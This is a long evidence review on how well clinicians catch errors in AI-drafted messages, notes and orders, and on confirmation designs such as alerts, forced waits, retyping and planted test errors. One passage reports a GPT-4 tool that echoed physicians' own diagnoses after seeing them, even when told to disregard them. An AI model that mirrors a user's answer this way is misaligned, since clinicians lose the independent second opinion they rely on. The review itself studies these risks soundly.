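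In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI drafts. The average physician missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one physician fixed all four drafts. Even so, 15 considered the drafts safe to use and 18 trusted them.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. For every error, at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed.

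In the earlier potassium-drip example, a reviewer who missed errors at this rate would save about 67 of the 200 minutes lost per order, instead of 140.

The experiment was small, and its four errors can't represent all the mistakes an AI might make. The share of faulty drafts was also high, at 22%. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less attentive, since complacency grows with a system's reliability. If so, reviewers of a more accurate assistant would miss a larger share of its errors. Patients could still be better off, because fewer faulty replies could reach them overall. If 22% of drafts are faulty and reviewers miss two thirds of the errors, about 148 in every 1,000 replies go out wrong, compared with nine if 1% are faulty and reviewers miss 90%.

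Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have suspected a stomach bug even without the AI's draft.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Qazi and colleagues did use a comparison group in their 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Their 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on large language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to six sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

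*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the faulty advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it appeared, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians who read the faulty advice may have scored even lower.

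Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter can also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this reading, the trial shows that false information damages reasoning, but not that physicians defer to machines.

The trial can't settle the matter, partly because its comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised that group's scores. A physician who ignored all three faulty recommendations would still have lacked the help the other group had. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the lack of correct advice rather than from harm done by faulty advice.

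A trial could separate the explanations by giving two groups of physicians the same wrong suggestion, word for word, labelled as an AI's for one group and a colleague's for the other. A third group would get no suggestion. If physicians scored 75 without a suggestion, 65 after the colleague's and 58 after the AI's, wrong information from any source would lower scores by 10 points, and the AI label would lower them by another 7. If the two labelled groups scored the same, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. The trial should also include correct suggestions under both labels, to show whether physicians gain as much from trusting an AI when it is right as they lose when it is wrong.

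Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than a baseline without AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. As the reviews describe them, neither study compared the AI with a human adviser.

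The explanation for why clinicians miss errors matters when a hospital decides what to compare the assistant with. If any wrong draft misleads the person who signs it, a junior doctor's drafts carry the same danger, and the assistant is worse only if it makes more errors or errors that are harder to see. The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not make physicians immune to being misled, but it doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it.

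### What happens to drafts in real clinics

In live use, clinicians leave most drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three American pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafted replies to patients. In the second pilot, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, whereas participants in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent 35% to 45% of faulty drafts unedited.

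Uptake was higher at a Dutch university hospital. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who started from the draft in 58% of cases. In most of those cases, they deleted or rewrote nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept a substantial part of the draft. Clinicians who kept the text spent less time writing but more time reading first, and their total time was almost the same as for replies written from a blank page (153 seconds against 157). Researchers at New York University did find a saving of about 20 seconds, or 7%, per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

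The low uptake doesn't prove that clinicians review drafts carefully, because the figures don't show which drafts they discarded. A doctor may judge a draft by its style, and so discard a correct reply that sounds stiff or keep a wrong one that reads well.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth, helps to explain the rewriting. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges in which a patient had written to a primary care clinic and a clinician had replied without an AI draft. They used 144,000 of these to train models, took test messages from the rest, and compared the models' drafts with the clinicians' replies. Drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' text matched anything in the clinicians' replies. To turn the draft into her own reply,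 a clinician would have had to add more than half of the reply and delete most of the draft.

On a combined measure of additions and deletions, the best models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%, slightly more than the 24% reduction from using one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a heavily edited draft isn't necessarily wrong.

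The drafts did have one weakness that matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

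None of these live studies counted how many harmful errors clinicians let through. A study from Kenya comes closer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 16 clinics where staff could press a button in the record system to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes. The staff were mostly clinical officers, who aren't physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits and judged that the model had made a harmful recommendation in 115. The clinician appeared to have followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48.

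Overall, 58% of the harmful recommendations affected the final record, not far below the miss rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug. Some of the clinicians might have chosen that drug anyway, and follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. The tool also helped to remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's own first notes in 118 visits, compared with 67 visits in which its harmful advice affected the final record.

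### Errors in notes, and errors of omission

The evidence for human review is stronger when doctors check notes that software has written from a recording of the appointment. *For the record*, a review of this software (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026), reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are relatively easy to catch, though, because the doctor was in the room and a garbled word often looks wrong on the page.

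Language models make errors that fit the text better. O'Kane and colleagues cite rates of invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of these, 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about six serious inventions per 1,000 sentences of the note and about six serious omissions per 1,000 sentences of the conversation, so serious omissions outnumber serious inventions if the conversation has more sentences than the note. The simulation studies in the review suggest that omissions are also harder to spot. A reviewer has to remember the conversation to notice that an allergy is missing, whereas she can correct an invented one by reading the note.

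Clinicians do correct factual errors in AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 appointments at a Californian hospital system. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders for them, and 27.3% involved medication. Only 7.2% were changes of tone or certainty. In one typical correction, a clinician changed an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to "500 mg". But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the figures show which errors clinicians find but not how many they overlook.

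### Hardly any evidence on drafted orders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often clinicians accept, change or reject an AI's drafted orders in live care, or how many wrong ones they sign. Yet products that draft orders already exist. Suki (2025) announced in April of that year that clinicians could speak an order and have its assistant stage it, and the tools from Oracle and Carbon Health also prepare orders. The companies must have the data, since every approval and change leaves a record.

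The closest evidence comes from tests. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven critical care clinicians reviewed drug regimens that four older models, including GPT-4, had drafted for eight intensive-care cases. They found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per regimen, depending on the model, and would have continued 55% to 67% of the drugs. This shows that specialists can find many errors when that is their whole task. It doesn't show what share they missed, because nobody had established how many errors the regimens contained.

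A hospital-wide acceptance rate for orders would also be a poor guide to any one doctor's behavior, because doctors can differ widely in how often they accept suggestions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with suggested text. Two accepted 68% and 66% of the suggestions, and the third accepted 41%.

The findings on messages and diagnoses may not fully apply to orders, which are in some ways easier to check. An order has only a handful of fields, the correct dose often follows from a rule, and the software can compare both with the record. A pharmacist may also review a drug order before the patient gets the drug, whereas a doctor's reply goes straight to the patient. Checking an order against a drug catalogue would catch a misspelled drug name, one of the errors that most physicians in Biro and colleagues'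 study missed.

Other differences could make errors harder to notice in orders than in messages. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had twelve and a half minutes per case, while a doctor on a morning round may spend a few seconds on an order card. A message also contains an explanation that the doctor can disagree with, while an order may be only a drug and a dose. The errors about the clot and the ketoacidosis resemble ordering errors, since both drafts left out urgent action. Clinicians probably tend to miss such errors in orders too, but the figure of two thirds may be too high or too low for orders.

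### Why careful people miss errors

Clinicians may miss errors in an AI's draft because fluent, confident writing can seem more reliable than it is, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee insisted on never simply adopting an AI's answer, but three participants recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. Clinicians do sometimes notice misplaced confidence, and the 30 interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* listed overconfident statements without evidence among their reasons for editing.

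Time pressure matters more when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can compare a dose with a blood result in seconds, but confirming that no earlier specialist advised against the drug might take ten minutes in the record, so she is more likely to accept the assistant's statement without checking it.

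Reviewing AI drafts involves a trade-off between safety and speed. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They changed only about 8% of the content but saved no review time, because they still had to check everything. A hospital that sees large time savings from an assistant should therefore find out whether they come from faster drafting or from less thorough checking.

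Unlike a wrong dose, an omission such as a missing referral isn't on the screen, so the doctor can notice it only by thinking through the case herself. The draft makes that less likely because it supplies a plausible answer before she has formed her own. Biro and colleagues mention the related problems of confirmation bias, in which a physician assumes that the AI's reply agrees with her own view, and functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer keeps her from seeing alternatives. Only five of the 20 physicians in their study flagged the missed ketoacidosis.

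Finally, people may check less when they share responsibility. A doctor who knows that software has screened an order and that a pharmacist will see it later can reasonably feel that her own check isn't decisive. The pharmacist may feel the same about an order that a doctor has signed. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, pairs of people on a simulated flight task were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation failed to report.

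### The case for the reviewer

Human review still has some value. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught a third of the errors, and the Kenyan clinicians did not act on 42% of the harmful advice. The Dartmouth physician asked about pregnancy, which checking the draft's facts would not have prompted, because nothing in the draft was necessarily false.

Live trials also give some reason to doubt that doctors simply copy what an AI has drafted. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot whose output physicians could use in the consultation. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes who had received that output, and did little better than chance. If the physicians had copied the chatbot's text wholesale, the notes should have been easier to tell apart. The result doesn't show that the physicians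 would have noticed an error in that text.

Sceptics can answer that doctors also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. When they overruled the AI, their final diagnosis was right only 31.7% of the time. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

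These results strengthen the earlier argument for fewer confirmations, since they suggest that reviewers spoil a non-negligible share of correct proposals. But in image reading, the AI and the clinician see the same picture. A doctor confirming a proposal may also know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient vomited her last tablet or told the nurse she won't take potassium again. The doctor's review is likely to add least where it only repeats a calculation that software can do more reliably.

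### What is left of 10,000 proposals

A hospital will usually have both a software check and a human reviewer, so the number that matters is how many errors get past both. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 proposals and 1% are faulty, as in the earlier example. A judge like Gemma 3, which flags 85% of faults, misses 15 of the 100. Assume for now that someone corrects every fault it flags. The usual estimate of what remains is:

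errors remaining = N × r × u × m

The number of errors that both the software and the reviewer miss is N × r × u × m, where N is the number of proposals, r is the share that are faulty, u is the share of faults the software misses, and m is the share of the remaining faults the reviewer misses. If 1% of 10,000 proposals are faulty, the software misses 15% of the faults, and the reviewer misses 30% of the rest, 4.5 errors remain (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.3). With the reviewer miss rate from Biro and colleagues' simulation, 10 remain.

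Multiplying u by m assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the errors that got past the software as she is at catching all the others. That is unlikely, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faults are visible on the card, such as a tenfold dose, and 20 are hidden, such as a false value that the rest of the card repeats. These numbers are invented, but the totals match the example above:

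| | Visible faults | Hidden faults | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed by the software | 4 (5%) | 11 (55%) | 15 |
| Missed by a reviewer working alone | 12 (15%) | 18 (90%) | 30 |
| Missed by both | 0.6 | 9.9 | 10.5 |

The software still misses 15% of errors overall and the reviewer 30%, but 10.5 errors remain instead of 4.5, almost all of them hidden faults. The formula gives the right answer only if m is the reviewer's miss rate for errors the software has already missed, which here is 10.5 out of 15, or 70%.

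In the worst case, the reviewing doctor misses every error the software misses, so all 15 remain, whether she misses 30% of errors overall or two thirds. Something close to this could happen if both rely on the same faulty data. For example, if a card shows another patient's potassium of 3.2, both will find that 30 mEq is the correct dose.

The estimate also assumed that someone corrects every flagged fault. If the software only displays a warning, the fault is corrected only if the doctor takes the warning seriously, and three out of four of Gemma 3's warnings would be false. If she dismissed one in ten of the 85 correct warnings, another 8.5 errors would get through, for a total of 19. That is more than four times the original estimate, and it still excludes the orders and referrals that the assistant should have proposed but didn't.

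A hospital can find its own figure by testing reviewers with faulty proposals that its software has let through. If it tests them with a typical mix of errors, it will measure the 30% rather than the 70%.

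## Do prompts, delays and forced checks make people confirm more carefully?

A hospital can make a confirmation step harder to click through by showing a warning, keeping the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds, making the doctor type something, or blocking the order until she has spoken to a pharmacist. Hospitals tried all of these in electronic ordering long before language models. Some reduced errors, and an ethics board stopped one because it worked so well.

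### How often doctors dismiss drug alerts

When a doctor orders two drugs that can interact, the record system commonly shows a warning. She can cancel the order or override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, report a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Rates for allergy alerts can be higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023.

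Many overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs for years with regular blood tests, or the "allergy" may be an upset stomach from a painkiller. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ran from 3.2% to over 90%, a range too wide to be much use to any one hospital. The reasons doctors enter don't help much either, because one of the most common, "will monitor", doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

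When doctors wrongly override alerts, people usually blame alert fatigue, meaning that doctors see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying attention to the relevant ones. Researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The paper points out that fatigue should raise override rates for every type of alert. If doctors wrongly override one type far more than the others, they may be misjudging that risk, or the alert may be badly designed. Fewer alerts would help with fatigue, but a misjudged risk needs a clearer warning.

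Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening allergic reactions, almost the same rate as for milder ones. This looks like alert fatigue, but outdated allergy entries could produce the same pattern, because they set off false alerts however severe the reaction they describe.

Even when alerts change what doctors prescribe, patients may not benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight studies with a comparison group, covering 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that a doctor changed a prescription. The odds of harmful interactions fell by 14%, but the range of uncertainty ran from a 44% fall to a 34% rise.

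The same could happen to warnings from a judge model. If the doctor in the earlier example dismissed 80% of them regardless of whether they were right, she would dismiss 68 of the 85 correct ones. With only one or two warnings a day, though, she might do much better.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Orders for the wrong patient are easier to study, because researchers can find them in the record system's logs. Suppose a doctor orders potassium for Maria Keller at 09:00, cancels the order at 09:04, and orders the same thing for another patient at 09:06. She probably had the wrong chart open. The retract-and-reorder measure searches the logs for this sequence:

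1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. The same clinician places the order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues checked the measure by interviewing clinicians soon after the event. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76.2%) were real wrong-patient orders. A false alarm can arise when a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then needs the same test for the next patient.

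Adelman and colleagues used this measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives this as 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one in six clinicians made the mistake at least once. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year at an average hospital.

The interviews also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors, according to Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Researchers had suspected that doctors were clicking on the neighbouring name in a list, but this explained only 10.6%.

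### One click, retyping or a short wait

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the screen would open. A control group had neither check.

The single click cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping cut them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so retyping was clearly better. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that retyping also took longer, adding 6.6 seconds per session.

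That extra time makes the result harder to interpret, because typing may work by making the doctor recall or look up who the patient is, or by keeping her on the screen longer. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a wait without typing in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*. In five New York emergency departments, a screen with the patient's name, birth date and record number appeared at the start of each ordering session, and doctors couldn't close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its starting level.

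| Check | Fall in wrong-patient events | Added effort per session | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% | One click | About 6 months |
| Retyping (Adelman and colleagues) | 40% | 6.6 seconds | About 6 months |
| Forced wait (Green and colleagues) | 30%, later 24.8% | 4.2 seconds | 2 years |
| Retyping, one emergency department | 35% | 6.2 seconds, 4.0 with practice | 8 weeks |

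Only the first two rows come from a randomised trial, and their percentages are reductions in odds. In the small project in the last row, doctors said they often noticed they had the wrong patient before typing anything. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that part of the benefit comes from the pause itself.

The lasting effect in New York is surprising given the figures for drug alerts. Doctors backed out of only about one ordering session in 200, so the screen was unnecessary almost every time, yet it still helped after two years. One likely reason is that a doctor already knows which patient she meant and can check in a few seconds, whereas with a drug alert she has to weigh a risk she has often weighed before.

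The screen still took a lot of physicians' time. Doctors looked at it for an average of 4.2 seconds, and Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours, or nearly 1,300 screens. Doctors would have corrected these mistakes themselves within minutes, whereas the harm comes from mistakes they don't notice. Spector and colleagues cite an estimate that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach a patient. If that holds for wrong-patient orders, and the screen prevents both in the same proportion, keeping one error from reaching a patient could take as much as 150 hours of physicians' time.

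The earlier examples used invented figures of 10,000 minutes lost to a wrong potassium drip and five minutes lost to a needless blood test. With those figures, the screen would save just enough time to offset the time it takes if every order were a potassium drip, but before a routine test it would take far more time than it saved.

Some measures take none of the doctor's time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.6 million orders, links a photograph of the patient at the top of the record to significantly fewer wrong-patient orders. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events in a children's hospital system. Neither study was randomised, and patients with a photograph may differ from those without one, but a photograph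 would be easy to add to the card.

A randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians, described by Spector and colleagues, found that limiting them to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient orders compared with allowing four. American safety guidance had recommended this limit in 2016.

### When a stop is too hard to pass

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger measure at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. Warfarin thins the blood, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause bleeding. Doctors in the control group who ordered both drugs followed usual practice. Those in the other group met what the researchers called a nearly hard stop. They couldn't continue without calling the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*.

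The stop made doctors less likely to reorder the drug. After 57.2% of the 194 alerts in that group, the doctor did not reorder it within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group. But the stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. Penn Medicine reports that the delays harmed none of the four.

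Whether the board was right depends on how many of the prevented combinations would have led to a serious bleed, which the trial didn't show. At the control group's rate, doctors would have given up the combination after about 26 of the 194 alerts, but they did so after 111. The stop therefore prevented about 85 risky combinations, at least for ten minutes. If one in 20 of these would have led to a serious bleed, the stop prevented about four bleeds and caused four delays. With closer blood monitoring, there might have been almost no bleeds to prevent, and the delays would have had almost no benefit.

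A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital uses several levels of alert for problem prescriptions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's rules had flagged in 2024. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they appeared on. Warnings, which required doctors to revise the prescription or write a reason for keeping it, stopped 54.2%. Mandatory stops, which doctors could pass only by revising the prescription, stopped 96.9%. Alerts that doctors can ignore apparently have almost no effect, but the hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level of alert doesn't explain the whole gap.

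The Shanghai system also has a weakness. When a doctor wrote a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist could refuse the prescription. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software issued it. Time ran out in 295 of 1,384 such reviews, about one in five. Doctors do need a way to override a stop, but someone should have to choose the override rather than have the software treat a busy pharmacist's silence as approval.

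### Should the doctor decide before she sees the AI's answer?

The software could require the doctor to enter her own answer before it shows the AI's, so that she has a number of her own to compare with the assistant's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps from the start. The other group wrote down their own answers, gave them to the AI together with the case, and then kept or revised them.

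Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% overall. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. The difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

This doesn't settle whether answering first would help with confirmation steps. The AI scored between 87% and 90% by itself, so a physician who followed it did well. Answering first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers didn't plant any errors to test that. Among the physicians who answered first, revising improved the treatment decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

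The trial exposed a flaw in the answer-first design, which is that the AI tended to agree with the physician's answers when it had seen them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had worked alone. This sometimes happened even though it had been instructed to disregard what the physician had written. A doctor who enters 40 mEq and then sees the assistant propose 40 may just be seeing her own answer repeated. To give her an independent second opinion, the software has to finalize the assistant's proposal before the model receives her answer, and hide the proposal until she has committed to that answer.

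Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure. For a doctor with 40 proposals a day, even half a minute each would add 20 minutes.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

AI Consult reverses the roles, with the AI checking the clinician. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it with GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response. A green tick needs no action. A yellow bell is one the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up flags a safety-critical problem, and she must view and acknowledge it before continuing, although the decision remains hers.

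Penda had to work out when the tool should interrupt. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. The final version runs in the background whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis. Penda also had to make red alerts harder to trigger, because the tool flagged every gap in a patient's history. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, a loop the engineers had to fix.

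The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

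The study may overstate the effect. Several of the researchers work for Penda, and others work for OpenAI, which makes the model. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Errors in taking the patient's history, which fuller notes would affect most, fell by 32%. Fuller notes are less likely to explain the fall in treatment errors, because a fuller note would still show the wrong drug.

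Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red response fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors, though some may have learned what to type to avoid red responses. Even at 35%, a clinician who saw 30 patients a day would get red responses in about ten visits. Yet every clinician with the tool who answered the survey said it improved their care. People may put up with frequent alerts if most of them are worth reading.

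### Matching the effort to the harm

Taken together, these studies support a graded confirmation step. Interruptions should be rare enough, or right often enough, that the doctor still reads them. The effort should rise with the harm a wrong order can do, and for the most dangerous orders she should have to produce an answer of her own instead of clicking. She also needs a way past every stop. For the potassium example, a hospital might choose something like this (an illustration, not medical guidance):

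| Proposal | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|
| Repeat blood test with the next draw | Nothing |
| 30 mEq of potassium by mouth | Read the card and press "Order 30 mEq by mouth" |
| Potassium by drip | Type the patient's initials and her own intended rate before the card shows the assistant's |
| Drip above the hospital's maximum rate | Call a pharmacist, or press "Emergency" and state a reason, which also alerts the pharmacist |

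The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. A large randomised trial supports the use of initials. The case for asking for the intended rate is inferred from studies of anchoring, and asking takes up some of the time the assistant saves. The emergency button addresses the problem in Philadelphia, where a phone call was too slow for four patients, but doctors may start pressing it whenever the pharmacy doesn't pick up, so a hospital would have to review each use soon afterwards.

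Since interruptions cause most wrong-patient orders, software could also reserve the identity check for times when the doctor may have been interrupted. It could prompt her for the initials again if she has opened another chart since the card appeared or has left the card for ten minutes. If she approves a proposal seconds after requesting it, the name and photograph on the card may be enough. Hospitals could test this rule with the retract-and-reorder measure.

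### What the logs say about a review

A hospital that adds prompts, delays or forced checks needs to know whether doctors are reviewing more carefully or just waiting longer. Its logs contain several measures of this, but all of them can be misleading.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. A doctor who approves an order in half a second has not really reviewed it, but longer times are much less informative. In New York, doctors who found they had the wrong patient looked at the screen for 4.9 seconds on average, and the others for 4.1. That difference is far too small to separate careful reviews from careless ones. The overall average was 4.2 seconds, including a 2.5-second delay forced by the software. A long time may also mean that the doctor took a phone call while the card was open.

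Edits can leave the error in, as they did in the study of AI-drafted messages. Counting changes to a drug, dose or route is more informative than counting all edits. A fall in edits could mean that the assistant has improved or that doctors have stopped reading.

Override rates depend heavily on what the software flags. In April 2024, pharmacists in Shanghai revised the rule for children's doses of one nasal spray. The spray had been flagged two to four times a month. In May it was flagged 3,022 times, and doctors corrected most of those prescriptions. This spray alone raised the share of flagged prescriptions that the system stopped that year from about 24% to 33%. Someone who saw only the overall figure might have thought doctors had become more careful.

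Doctors can also ignore a warning in practice that the log records as accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Ray and colleagues recommend tracking the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately and treating a large, lasting fall from the starting level as alert fatigue. If that share dropped from 80% to 60% over a year, the hospital would have a problem even if the override rate hadn't changed. The drawback is that clinicians have to judge a sample of cases by hand.

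Quickly cancelled orders reveal errors that got past the confirmation step, including errors other than choosing the wrong patient. At one large health system, clinicians cancelled 1.8% of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes, and in 29% of those cases they reordered with a change, such as a new dose or frequency. Spector and colleagues tested a version of this measure that looks for wrong frequencies, and 130 of the 151 events it flagged were real errors. A hospital could use the same method to find AI proposals that a doctor approved, then cancelled and replaced.

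A hospital would first need to check the automated search it uses to find wrong-patient orders. The standard version excludes orders created by computers, so it might skip an assistant's orders altogether. It also counts an error only when the same clinician cancels and reorders. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes a study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication errors, which the standard search would therefore miss. Most importantly, the search finds only errors that somebody noticed, so if doctors become less attentive after signing, retractions fall and the hospital looks safer.

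Planted errors avoid that problem because the hospital knows the right answer. Airport security services already test their staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a hospital, the assistant would occasionally show a proposal with a deliberate fault and record whether the doctor caught it.

Small samples make individual scores unreliable. If a doctor misses 6 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. If similar colleagues together miss 30 of 100, the plausible range for the group's rate is narrower, from 21% to 40%. The pooled figure is good enough to compare two designs of the confirmation step, but it gives little information about any one doctor.

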